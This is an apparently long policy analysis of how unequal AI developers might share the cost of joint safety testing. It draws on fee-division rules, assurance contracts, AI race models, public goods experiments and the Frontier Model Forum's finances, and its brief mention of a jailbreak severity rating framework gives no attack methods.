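Both the Shapley rule and the revenue rule keep every company below its stand-alone cost. They also keep every pair below what the pair would pay on its own, which is a separate requirement. Fees of 1.9, 4.9 and 5.2 would meet the first requirement, but the small and middle companies would together pay 6.8 for tests they could build for 5, so they would do better to leave as a pair.

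The revenue rule passes here because the richest company also needs the most testing, which is often not true of AI developers. A network equipment maker with revenue of 100 might need only the cheapest test, and would leave if billed 9.6. A start-up with revenue of 5 that lets anyone download its model might need the most expensive one. Under the Shapley rule, the start-up would owe 9.17, or 76% of the bill. It would save 2.83 compared with building the test alone, but it might not have the money, which a comparison with stand-alone cost doesn't measure.

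The Shapley rule also depends on what companies say they need. If the tests are open to everyone, the middle company can claim to need only the first layer, pay 0.67 and use the second layer anyway. The large company's fee then rises to 10.67. A club can prevent this by giving members access only to the layers they pay for. Revenue is easier to verify than need, at least for listed companies, so a body with open tests may prefer a revenue rule even where revenue is a poor measure of need.

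One advantage of the Shapley rule is that existing members gain when someone joins. If a fourth company needs the test that costs 5, it pays 1.5, and the fees for the small, middle and large companies fall to 0.5, 1.5 and 8.5. The large company saves 0.67, the same as the middle one, even though the newcomer contributes nothing to the last layer.

An evaluation body also has to decide whether to charge by the year or by the test. In Tsoy's model of companies that buy access to a language model, a fee per token makes them use it less, while a fixed subscription leaves their use unchanged. Safety testing probably works the same way. If a run costs $10 but the body charges $60 to recover the cost of building the test, a developer will skip a run that it values at $30. An annual fee plus $10 per run avoids this, although a company that rarely tests then pays for capacity it hardly uses.

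All these rules divide a known cost, but some shared work is closer to research, because nobody knows in advance whether a new testing method will succeed. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, shows that both an equal split of the rewards and a winner-takes-all prize lead to the wrong amount of effort. If those who did not make the breakthrough gain too much from it, everyone waits for somebody else and gives up too early. If they lose by it, they keep working on hopeless projects for fear that a rival will get there first. The best contract gives the others something, but less than the winner. This result holds when researchers differ in resources but fails when they differ in skill, because one bonus cannot suit them all, and AI developers differ in both.

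### Pledges that bind only if others join

A developer may be willing to pay its share but hold back for fear of being the only one to pay. A conditional pledge removes that risk. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses a simple version, in which an organiser builds the project if pledges cover its cost and otherwise refunds everyone.

Suppose a secure test environment costs 12 and is worth 4, 6 and 8 to three companies. None would build it alone. If they pledge 3, 4 and 5, no company gains by pledging less, because the project would then fail. The same is true if they pledge 0, 4 and 8, or 4, 6 and 2. The refund protects companies from paying for a failed project, but it does not determine how much each company should pay for a successful one.

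Every company pledging nothing is also an equilibrium, since none would gain by covering the full 12 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude such outcomes by keeping only equilibria in which each company's pledge is still a best choice when others might make small mistakes. The remaining outcomes are exactly those in the core, meaning that no group of companies could do better on its own. The proof assumes that every company knows what the project is worth to the others, which competing developers have good reason to hide.

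The problem of who pays gets worse if companies can only pledge a fixed amount or stay out. Suppose the project is valuable enough to all three companies, and the fixed amounts are 4, 6 and 8. The large company and either of the others can reach the target of 12, so the small and middle companies would each like to wait for the other to pledge. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) proves that any group just big enough to reach the target is an equilibrium, as long as each company's contribution is small enough relative to its reward. In this example, every such group includes the large company.

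In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger device, the dominant assurance contract. As Cashman (2026) explains in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, it adds a bonus to the refund. Suppose the organiser asks the three companies for 3, 4 and 5 and promises that if the project fails, each company that pledged will receive 0.5. When the other two pledge, a company gains 1, 2 or 3 by joining them. When they don't, it gains 0.5. Pledging is better in both cases, so all three pledge and the organiser never pays the bonus.

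This works only if the organiser has money to risk and a fairly good idea of what each company would pay. If it asked the smallest company for 4.5, that company would refuse, and the organiser would owe 0.5 to each of the other two. Every pledge also has to be necessary, because if two were enough, the third company would do better to wait and use the environment for free.

Too large a bonus makes failure attractive. In one version of the scheme, companies choose their own pledges and, if the project fails, split a total bonus *B* in proportion to those pledges. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) reports that an equilibrium exists only if *B* is no larger than the project's total value minus its cost, which is 18 − 12 = 6 in this example. With a bonus of exactly 6, only one set of pledges works: 2.67, 4 and 5.33, or two-thirds of what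 the project is worth to each company. The largest company would gain 2.67 if the project succeeded and receive the same amount from the bonus if it failed. A well-chosen bonus can therefore also determine how much each company pays, but with a bonus even slightly above 6, at least one company would always prefer to make the project fail. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) addresses timing, giving conditions under which companies pledge as soon as they arrive.

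*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) finds that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when each extra contribution adds a constant amount of benefit, but lowers the total payoff when contributions must reach a threshold. A bank of test questions resembles the first case, since half the questions are still useful. A secure test environment resembles the second, since it is not useful when only half built.

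Cashman proposes keeping the pledges secret. In the example of a university letter, signatures become public only if at least 200 faculty members sign; otherwise the letter and its signatures are destroyed. Cashman has controversial opinions in mind, but a developer might also sign a funding commitment more readily if no rival or investor could learn that it had signed one that failed. Secrecy would not remove the developer's incentive to let others pay.

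### Matching and exclusion

Matching makes giving cheaper. In the two-company example, a giver got back 0.8 of each unit it contributed. If a foundation added 25 cents to every dollar, the giver would get back exactly 1. With any larger match, each company would contribute everything, regardless of its patience or what its partner did. This works even with endowments of 8 and 2, for which no threat was strong enough. A match just above 25 cents would cost the foundation a little over 2.5 units a year.

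The companies could instead match each other's contributions. The smaller one might promise 1 for every 4 from the larger one, in proportion to their endowments of 2 and 8. The larger company would then spend 4 and receive 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it would have no reason to accept. With endowments of 7 and 3, it would spend 7 and receive 0.8 × 10 = 8. Mutual matching has the same limit as repeated contributions, but it can work in a single round if the promises are binding.

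Small companies with little interest in a project will contribute only if their contributions are matched very generously. In the one-time model with budgets of 100, 20 and 5, an extra unit of funding was worth 0.22 to the middle company and 0.06 to the smallest. The middle company would start giving only if someone added more than 3.5 units for each unit the company gave, and the smallest only if the match exceeded 17. A sponsor that wanted these companies to participate would find it simpler to pay for the work and ask them for something other than money.

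Matching can also waste money on contributions that companies would have made anyway. If the sponsor matches every contributor, much of its money goes to the large company, which was already giving 10. Matching only new contributions avoids this but penalises companies that gave early. Companies that contribute in kind can also overvalue their engineers' time to claim a larger match.

Partners can exclude a non-payer without a sponsor. If they can do so in the same year, a company with 7 would receive 8 by contributing but have only its 7 if it held back, so it contributes however little it cares about the future. A company with 8 whose partner has 2 would still be indifferent, but it would have a reason to pay if it had to give only 4.

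Excluding companies that do not pay works only if the owner can withhold something worth more to them than the fee, such as a hidden test set. An owner that closed published software to charge for it would lose the outside users who find its faults. The fee also has to suit very different companies. If access is worth 4 to the smallest of three companies and 6 and 8 to the others, a uniform fee of 5 keeps the smallest out. That company loses a benefit of 4, and the others save nothing because the test already exists.

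The threat to exclude may not be credible either. If an accident at the smallest company would also hurt the paying members' sales, they would want that company to use the test even if it refused to pay, and the company might know this. Charging by size reduces the problem, since a small company is less likely to refuse a small fee. Members could also let a non-payer run the test but deny it some other benefit, such as a vote on how the test works.

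### Evolutionary models of unequal AI developers

Real companies may copy successful rivals instead of calculating the best response to them. Evolutionary game theory studies populations that behave like this, and a group of researchers has applied it to AI races. In their base model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race to finish a fixed number of steps and win a large prize. In each step they can follow safety precautions, which take money and time, or ignore them and move faster. Ignoring them creates a risk that the winner suffers a disaster and loses everything.

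Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, use this model to study developers with different positions in a network. If unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, and the prize is close enough to outweigh everything else, safety is best for the group when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But when all developers interact equally, safety spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and between them developers race even though all of them would do better by slowing down.

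The researchers then placed the simulated developers, around a thousand in the larger runs, in networks where most had few connections and a few "hubs" had many. When the prize was close, this made unsafe development less common under almost all conditions. Hubs tended to choose safety when safety was best for the group, and others copied them. Forcing the best-connected developers to stay safe reduced unsafe development further. When the prize was far away, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub usually led the whole population to choose safety, sometimes even where faster development would have been better for everyone.

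This is not evidence that rich developers will fund safety. "Unequal" in the model refers to the number of connections. Hubs earn more because they take part in more races, and when the researchers divided earnings by the number of connections, the benefit of inequality almost vanished. Each simulated developer either always follows precautions or never does, so none can respond to what a rival did last time. They also cannot pay for anything that others could use. Habits in the model spread gradually through a population of a thousand, which cannot happen among the handful of large companies at the frontier of AI.

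In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) allow players to respond to each other. Their model has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move but differ in whether they start safe or unsafe. When higher-earning strategies spread quickly, which one does best depends on the maximum risk of losing everything. Always unsafe does best at 10%, starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90%.

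The researchers compared the model with the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analysis. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. The model fitted the data best when earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread, so the fit is weak support for the theory. If the effect of falling behind is real, a smaller developer may be most tempted to skip testing, and a fee that slows it further could increase that temptation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, with language models as the players, but keeps the same rules for progress and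 risk.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a leader and a follower that calculate instead of imitating. The two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. They race when that risk is low and hold back, without government involvement, when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last. For example, if joint racing raises profits by 10% a year and the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development, both firms prefer restraint to a permanent race once the risk exceeds 5% a year.

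Faster progress on safety makes restraint more likely in this model. Better shared testing might speed up that progress, but firms in the model cannot pay for it because they have no control over the speed of safety progress. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. An outside evaluator that saw AI models before release could shorten that delay, which would give companies a reason to fund one even if its tests found nothing.

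Few models let a smaller developer use what a larger one has learned. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower starts six months behind and is assumed to accumulate safety knowledge at half the leader's rate, and in one scenario an agreement commits the follower to the leader's safety research. Models more often treat the developers as identical, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as standard for models of this kind. A review of the field, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the effect of shared safety infrastructure on companies' incentives as an open question.

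## Laboratory experiments with unequal contributors

Economists test theories of voluntary funding with the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and privately decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of how much each gave. At the end, the experimenter pays the players money for their tokens.

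Suppose two players have 50 tokens each and the experimenter multiplies contributions by 1.6. If one gives 30 and the other gives 10, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player gets 32. The first ends the round with 52 tokens and the second with 72. Each would have had 80 if they had both given everything, and 50 if they had both given nothing.

As in the earlier two-company example, each token given returns only 0.8 tokens to the giver, so a selfish player who expected a single round would give nothing. Real players often give half or more of their tokens, so experimenters can measure whether inequality changes how much they give.

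### Unequal endowments alone

Cherry, Kroll and Shogren compared groups with equal and unequal endowments in *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on public good contributions* (2005). They recruited about 120 people, who played one round for real money in groups of four strangers. The unequal groups contributed less, according to the literature review in *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* (2023).

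Cherry and colleagues also varied where the endowment came from, since people might be less willing to give away money they had earned, but this made no significant difference. Kroll, Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on contributions*, repeated the comparison in a best-shot game, where only the largest contribution counts, and found signs that the origin of the money might matter there. In the ordinary game, everybody should give the same share of their endowment, whether they want the best result for themselves or for the group. A best-shot game needs only one contributor, so the players have to settle who it will be.

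Other experiments on unequal endowments have had conflicting results. Buckley and Croson (2006), in *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, reported that inequality increased contributions. Poorer players gave about as many tokens as richer ones, and therefore a larger share of what they had. At least two other experiments found no effect. The degree of inequality may explain some of the conflict. *Fairness views and cooperation* describes an experiment by Keser and colleagues in which contributions were significantly lower when endowments were strongly unequal than when they were weakly unequal. A more recent experiment with about 180 people, *The Impact of Resource Inequality on Cooperative Behavior in Social Dilemmas* (2025), found no significant difference in contribution rates between its equal and unequal conditions.

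The experimental results are more consistent on how players divide the burden. Rich players usually give more tokens than poor players, as Olson expected, but a smaller share of their endowment. In the 2025 experiment, players with the larger endowment gave 46% of it on average, while those with the smaller endowment gave 65%. At those rates, a player with 40 tokens would give about 18 and a player with 20 would give 13.

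This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the richest contributor pays alone. Most of these games don't test that prediction, though, because players always get back less than they contribute. Chan and colleagues (1996), in *The voluntary provision of public goods under varying income distributions*, used a game based on the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. Total contributions rose with inequality, as the model predicts. But poor players gave more than predicted and rich players gave less, so the model predicted the total more accurately than the split between rich and poor.

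### Endowments and productivity together

Players can also differ in productivity, meaning how much the pot gains from each token they give.

Hauser and colleagues varied inequality in both endowment and productivity in an online experiment with 436 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They paired participants anonymously and told each player the other's endowment and productivity. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another, so nobody knew which round would be the last. After every round, players saw what their partner had given. Participants earned $1 for taking part and an average bonus of $1.70.

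The experiment had five versions. The surplus in the last column is the pair's gain as a percentage of the 100 tokens they started each round with.

| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Share given | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
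| Aligned (richer player more productive) | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned (richer player less productive) | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Unequal endowments alone reduced contributions by 23 percentage points, while unequal productivity alone had almost no effect. When the richer player was also more productive, the harm from unequal endowments disappeared and the surplus was largest.

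This match between money and skill helped for two reasons. The first is that the more productive member of each pair held more of the tokens, so full contribution would produce a surplus of 75% in the aligned version, compared with 60% with equal endowments and 45% in the misaligned version. Aligned pairs gave almost exactly the same share as pairs who differed only in productivity, so their extra surplus came from more valuable tokens rather than greater generosity.

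The second reason is that alignment changes what the rich player gains from cooperating. In the aligned version, the rich player gets back 0.95 for each token they give, so they lose 3.75 by giving all 75. If the partner also gives all 25 tokens, the rich player receives 16.25 from those and ends up 12.5 ahead. In the misaligned version, the rich player gets back only 0.65 for each token they give, so they lose 26.25 by giving all 75 and receive 23.75 from the partner's 25. Full cooperation therefore leaves the rich player 2.5 tokens worse off than if neither player gave anything.

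The choices in the misaligned version fit this calculation. Hauser and colleagues counted a choice as reciprocal if the player gave at least as large a share as the partner had given in the previous round. Poor players did this 86% of the time and rich players 45% of the time. In 12% of rounds, both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had. The rich player earned 90 tokens in those rounds and the poor player earned 40. If both had contributed everything, each would have earned 72.5.

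If misaligned pairs had given 73.5% of their tokens, as aligned pairs did, their surplus would still have been only about 33%. Roughly 22 points of the 32-point gap in surplus between the aligned and misaligned versions therefore come from who held the tokens, and 10 from misaligned pairs' lower willingness to give.

The published summary's claim that cooperation "quickly breaks down" when endowments and productivity are misaligned is stronger than the data support. Contributions in that version were low from the start and fell from 50% in the first five rounds to 44% in the last five. This decline was not statistically significant among the pairs who finished, but it was when the researchers added estimates for the pairs who dropped out. The clearest decline, from 54% to 44%, occurred when only endowments were unequal. Only 15 of the 218 pairs dropped out, and including them hardly changed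 the other results.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in person with 550 volunteers at Beijing Normal University, giving the unequal pairs endowments of 36 and 12 tokens. The main pattern held. Pairs gave around 70% under full equality, unequal productivity or aligned inequality, and about 55% when money and productivity were misaligned. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds in the aligned version, compared with 26.1% when only endowments differed and 18.3% in the misaligned version.

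A further 312 people played in groups of four, with two players of each type. Aligned groups again produced the largest surplus, but this time they gave about the same share as misaligned groups. The arithmetic advantage of skilled players having more resources therefore remained in the larger groups, but the effect on willingness to give did not. This advantage is a safer basis than the effect on giving for conclusions about an industry with more than two developers.

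Differences in productivity also matter less when companies give money, because a dollar from Google and a dollar from a start-up buy the same amount of an outside evaluator's time. The experiments apply more directly to contributions in kind, where the contributor's own skill determines the value of the contribution. In the misaligned version, the rich player also could not pay the more skilled partner to contribute instead, whereas a developer could.

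### Goods that need a minimum total

Experimenters use a threshold game to study goods that are useless when half built, such as a secure test environment. Players receive a fixed reward if together they contribute enough tokens to reach a target, and no reward otherwise. Contributing can be worthwhile even in a single round, because one player's tokens may be the ones that reach the target. But players lose what they gave if the group falls short, and any tokens beyond the target are wasted.

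Wang and colleagues also ran a threshold version with 554 people in pairs. Each player earned 20 tokens if the pair reached a target set at half of what they could contribute together. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the target less often than equal pairs, even when the richer player was also more productive. Many of the unequal pairs gave too little or too much in the early rounds. In a further test with 276 people in groups of four, the unequal groups' success rates stayed low throughout the game. Giving the more productive player the larger endowment had produced the best result in the ordinary game, but it reduced the surplus in the threshold version.

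The researchers attribute the difference to how players respond to each other's contributions. In the ordinary game, a player who gave more in one round tended to receive more from the partner in the next. In the threshold game, this relationship was weak or negative, because a player who sees the partner giving generously can give less and still reach the target. Reciprocity therefore does little to help unequal players agree on how to divide the target amount.

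*Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports a similar experiment with 558 people, who each played 20 rounds with one partner and 20 with another. About 90% of equal pairs and pairs with unequal productivity reached the target. Pairs with unequal endowments succeeded less often, though they improved with practice. Whether the richer player had twice or three times as much as the poorer one made little difference. In most failures, either the rich player alone or both players had given less than half of their endowment. The poor player alone was responsible in only a clear minority of failures.

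Older results are less consistent. Rapoport and Suleiman (1993) and Bernard and colleagues (2011) found lower contributions when endowments were unequal, while Croson and Marks found no significant effect in a 2000 meta-analysis or a 2001 experiment. The recent experiments are large and agree with each other, but overlapping teams ran them with similar rules, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent replications.

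A variant called the climate game replaces the reward with a possible loss. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011), players with unequal endowments contributed over successive rounds toward a fixed target. If the group missed it, all the players had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target. In the successful groups, rich players tended to signal early that they were willing to contribute more, and wealth differences tended to disappear by the end.

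*Cooperation and coordination* describes a climate game that Kline and colleagues published in 2018, in which rich players often gave more than they would have in an equal group, but poor players often cut their contributions by even more. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) likewise concludes that unequal resources lead to an unfair division of effort. Two simple changes appear to help. Milinski and colleagues found in 2011 that an intermediate target reduced the harm from inequality. In a 2017 experiment by Brekke and colleagues, it helped to describe the choice as how many tokens to contribute, instead of how many to keep or what percentage to give.

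Companies that build something together can easily use an intermediate target too. Developers could fund a secure environment in stages, so that each could see whether the others had paid for the first stage before committing to the second. But each stage would have to be useful by itself, or at least cost little enough that developers could accept losing the money.

### Equal amounts or equal proportions

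Unequal players struggle to agree on their shares because there is more than one reasonable way to divide the required contribution. In Wang and colleagues' threshold game, for example, two equally productive players with 36 and 12 tokens need to contribute 24 tokens between them, and each receives 20 if they succeed.

| Rule | Rich player gives | Poor player gives | Rich player's gain | Poor player's gain |
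|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Equal proportions | 18 | 6 | 2 | 14 |

If both players give equal amounts, they gain the same, but the poor player has to give everything. If they give equal proportions, they make the same relative sacrifice, but nearly all of the gain goes to the poor player. Each player can therefore defend the rule that favors them as the fair one. Players with equal endowments don't have this problem because each gives 12 under either rule.

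When the researchers in *Cooperation and coordination* asked players afterwards what would have been fair, by far the most common answer was giving equal proportions of their endowments. Yet only about a quarter of pairs with unequal endowments settled on this. Other pairs gave equal amounts, gave something in between, or gave nothing. People can endorse a principle in a questionnaire without paying anything, so a large developer's public support for fees based on revenue would be weak evidence that it would pay them.

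Wang and colleagues also estimated how much players cared about each rule, using a computer model in which simulated players learn from experience and dislike unequal contributions. In the ordinary game, the best fit gave no weight to differences in the number of tokens contributed and a weight of 14 to differences in the share given. By that estimate, a player would dislike a gap of 50 percentage points as much as losing 7 tokens. For the threshold game, the model needed some weight on both rules to fit the results. The researchers fitted the weights to the results of only five versions of each game, so the estimates show which concerns could explain the behaviour but don't measure them precisely.

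Concern for equal contributions can also waste resources. When one player in the threshold game was two or three times as productive as the other, the pair would have used the fewest tokens if that player had contributed everything. Pairs instead gave equal amounts, which used more tokens in total. Developers could make the same mistake if they insisted that everybody write the same number of test questions when only one of them had staff who could write good ones.

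The same experiment gives reason for caution about evolutionary models, which researchers also use to study AI races. When the researchers started the models from random behaviour, the models wrongly predicted that nobody would contribute if players were equally productive, and that only the more productive player would contribute if they were not. Once the researchers gave the models the players' actual first-round choices, the models correctly predicted the most common final outcome. Players' expectations before the game therefore had a large effect on how it ended, which suggests that a joint body's first fee schedule could be hard to change later.

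### Talking, punishing and joining

Most of these experiments forbade players to talk, which is probably their least realistic feature. Tavoni and colleagues found that communication dramatically increased success in their unequal groups. *Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment* (2023) reports a large body of evidence that communication helps in public goods games generally. Talking lets players agree on how to divide the contributions before anyone pays, a step that unequal players otherwise get wrong.

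Communication has less effect on people who never meant to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a climate game in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. This helped groups do better because cooperative players kept contributing even after their group had fallen behind. Committed free riders didn't change their behaviour. Regular meetings between companies may therefore be more useful for keeping willing contributors together than for recruiting reluctant ones.

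Punishment is a more forceful way to maintain contributions. In the usual design, players see what the others gave and can then pay a small amount to reduce someone's earnings by a larger amount. In equal groups, players mostly punish those who gave less than they did, which enforces a norm of equal contributions. In unequal groups, it is less clear whom to punish, because a poor player who gives 10 tokens may be sacrificing more than a rich player who gives 20.

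In *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations* (2013), Reuben and Riedl first surveyed people who were not playing and found that they held clear but conflicting views on what each player should contribute. In the game, contributions in every kind of group fell toward zero when players could not punish each other. When they could, contributions settled into stable patterns that depended on how the players differed. Some groups got everyone to contribute fully, and others enforced a fixed relation between the contributions of different players. Unequal groups can therefore agree on a norm and enforce it, even though outsiders disagree about which norm is right.

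To judge contributions fairly, however, players need to know who is rich. *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich* (Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2019) studied groups in which players could not see each other's wealth. They punished the poor and rewarded the rich, presumably because a small contribution looks stingy when nobody can see how little the giver had. A list of sponsors ranked by donation size also hides how much each could afford to give. Publishing contributions as a share of revenue would correct this, at least for companies that disclose their revenue.

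Companies rarely fine one another directly. They are more likely to set up a body with rules for its members. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl examined this situation in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Players first decided whether to join an organisation that would punish members who failed to contribute. Those who wanted to join then had to vote unanimously to establish it. Players who stayed out were free not to contribute and still shared the benefit.

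Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If all four join an organisation and contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If only three join, each member ends up with 24 and the outsider with 44, which is 12 more than the outsider would get by joining. The three members still have more than the 20 they would each have without an organisation, so self-interest alone would lead them to establish it.

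Players in the experiment often formed organisations, which raised both contributions and earnings. But they were unwilling to form one that let some players benefit without paying, even when its members would have gained from it. If companies behave similarly, the leading developers might reject a joint fund because a rival stayed outside, even if the fund would be worth its cost to them. However, the players in this experiment all had the same endowment. Members might resent a free-riding start-up much less than a free-riding competitor of their own size, and a fund that openly exempted small companies could avoid the objection.

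### From players to companies

The stakes in these games are tiny. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, 800 tokens were worth $1, so a rich player who contributed a full endowment of 75 tokens risked about 9 cents, an amount people can afford to give up to be fair. Students and online workers also spend their own winnings, whereas a manager who commits company money may have to justify it to a finance department, a board and shareholders. An experiment with managers deciding on real budgets would be much better evidence, but it would still leave out the internal approval that a company's decision needs.

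Players also have no reason to mind if their partner does well, whereas AI developers can be rivals, which can make cooperation worth less to them than the payoffs in these games imply. But the games might also understate how much companies would cooperate, since companies can sign contracts, hire one another and negotiate for months. The finding that players give half or more of their endowments therefore does not show whether developers would give more or less than that to a joint testing fund.

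The recent experiments also gave the richer player only two or three times as much as the poorer one, while the largest developers may have thousands of times the revenue of the smallest. In the threshold game, a threefold gap did about as much harm as a twofold one, but this doesn't show what a thousandfold gap would do, since the large partner would hardly miss anything the small one could contribute. The results are more informative about leading developers whose budgets differ by a factor of two or three than about a fund that also includes start-ups.

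Players in most of these games knew everyone's resources, and in the productivity experiments they knew exactly how much each token would produce. Developers are often uncertain about both each other's resources and how much a contribution will produce. Hauser and colleagues warn that it is hard to find the right amount of inequality when productivity is uncertain. Uncertainty about resources adds another problem, because a contributor that can't tell whether a small contribution reflects a small budget or a lack of generosity will find it hard to reciprocate fairly or to know when to complain.

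Some results depend less on these conditions. The extra value from giving resources to skilled contributors follows from arithmetic, so it should hold for contributions in kind whatever the giver's motives. Large and small companies also have the same conflicting interests over equal and proportional shares as the players with 36 and 12 tokens, and bigger sums would probably make them argue harder. It is more doubtful that companies would punish free riders at their own expense, because they would have to explain the lost profit to their owners.

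## Bodies that AI developers fund jointly

AI developers already fund some safety work jointly. The largest developers work together mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit trade association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and securing advanced models, runs working groups, and helps members warn each other about dangers. Members' fees fund it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

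### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership: the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. Under a 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, members also had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks.

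For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 60 on the usual tests and the newest model scores 80, a company whose model scores 65 would meet the definition. A developer can therefore be somewhat behind the leaders and still qualify, but the required score rises every year.

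These rules exclude most of the companies that make unequal funding difficult. A start-up that adapts a free model for hospitals doesn't qualify through that work, even if it is willing to pay. The Forum is therefore evidence about cooperation among a few companies with access to a lot of capital. Those companies were still very unequal in size when the Forum began. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $307 billion for 2023, while Anthropic was a young start-up.

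### What members pay and what they get

The Forum received $2,000,000 in membership dues and $1,096 from other sources between July 2023 and June 2024, according to its tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. Its annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year, which appears to be the same period, and $3 million for 2025.

Neither document explains how the members divide the costs, but equal dues of $500,000 would fit both totals, since four companies had directors on the board in the first period and the annual report lists directors from six. The tax return shows that the Forum was owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which could be one company's unpaid fee. Equal dues are only an inference, because the members could instead have agreed on a budget and divided it in proportion to revenue.

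If every member pays the same $500,000 in annual dues, the amount is trivial for the largest members. Alphabet took in that much revenue every 51 seconds in 2023. The same fee would be 10% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $5 million, so the Forum would probably need a different fee rule if it admitted small companies.

Equal dues would also be a long way from the prediction that the richest contributor pays for everything. One reason is that part of what the Forum provides is a club good. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about three subjects:

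- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

A company that stopped paying could lose access to these warnings, but it could still read the Forum's published guidance. Olson argued that large groups often supply public goods as a by-product of something that only members receive, and this partly describes the Forum. Membership may also bring good publicity, which alone could be worth $500,000 to a large company.

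The tax return describes a single class of voting members, each of which appoints one director. Google therefore has no more votes than Anthropic. A large company can easily accept this if it pays no more than the others, but it could cause conflict if fees rose with revenue.

Lack of money does not seem to have limited the Forum at first. In the year to June 2024 it spent $1.03 million, about half of its income, and made no grants. About a fifth of the spending was on legal fees. The Forum was still setting itself up. Its executive director started in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024.

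Its budget is still small compared with the cost of demanding tests. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one of the two financial years and 61% in the other, and most of the rest went on administration. At the higher share, a $3 million budget would provide about $1.8 million for programmes. At the prices EquiStamp's chief executive gave for unpublished software flaws to use in a cybersecurity test, that would buy between 18 and 36 flaws and leave nothing to pay the people who would turn them into a test.

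### Whether the payments have lasted

Two years after the Frontier Model Forum began, its annual report still listed a board representative from each of the four founders. The joint work continued in late 2026, when the Forum published a method for comparing how dangerous different jailbreaks are in cybersecurity. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes statements of support from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not quoted, but that doesn't show that it has left the Forum.

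The method combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Two developers that find the same jailbreak could then compare its severity on one scale. The Forum still has to check whether different assessors give similar ratings. If they don't, companies will share terms for describing severity but won't be able to compare their scores reliably.

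Anthropic's head of public affairs credited security experts at the member companies with developing the method. Members therefore contribute staff time as well as fees, so the published income understates their contribution. Outsiders can't tell how much time each company supplied, so a member could free ride on this part of the work without the public noticing.

The average payment per company also stayed at $500,000, because reported income and the number of companies on the board both rose by half between the two financial years. New members brought in more money, but there is no sign that existing members became willing to pay more as their models became more capable. Two years of accounts are too few to establish a trend, and they end before the incidents of summer 2026 that made safety testing more urgent.

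### The AI Safety Fund

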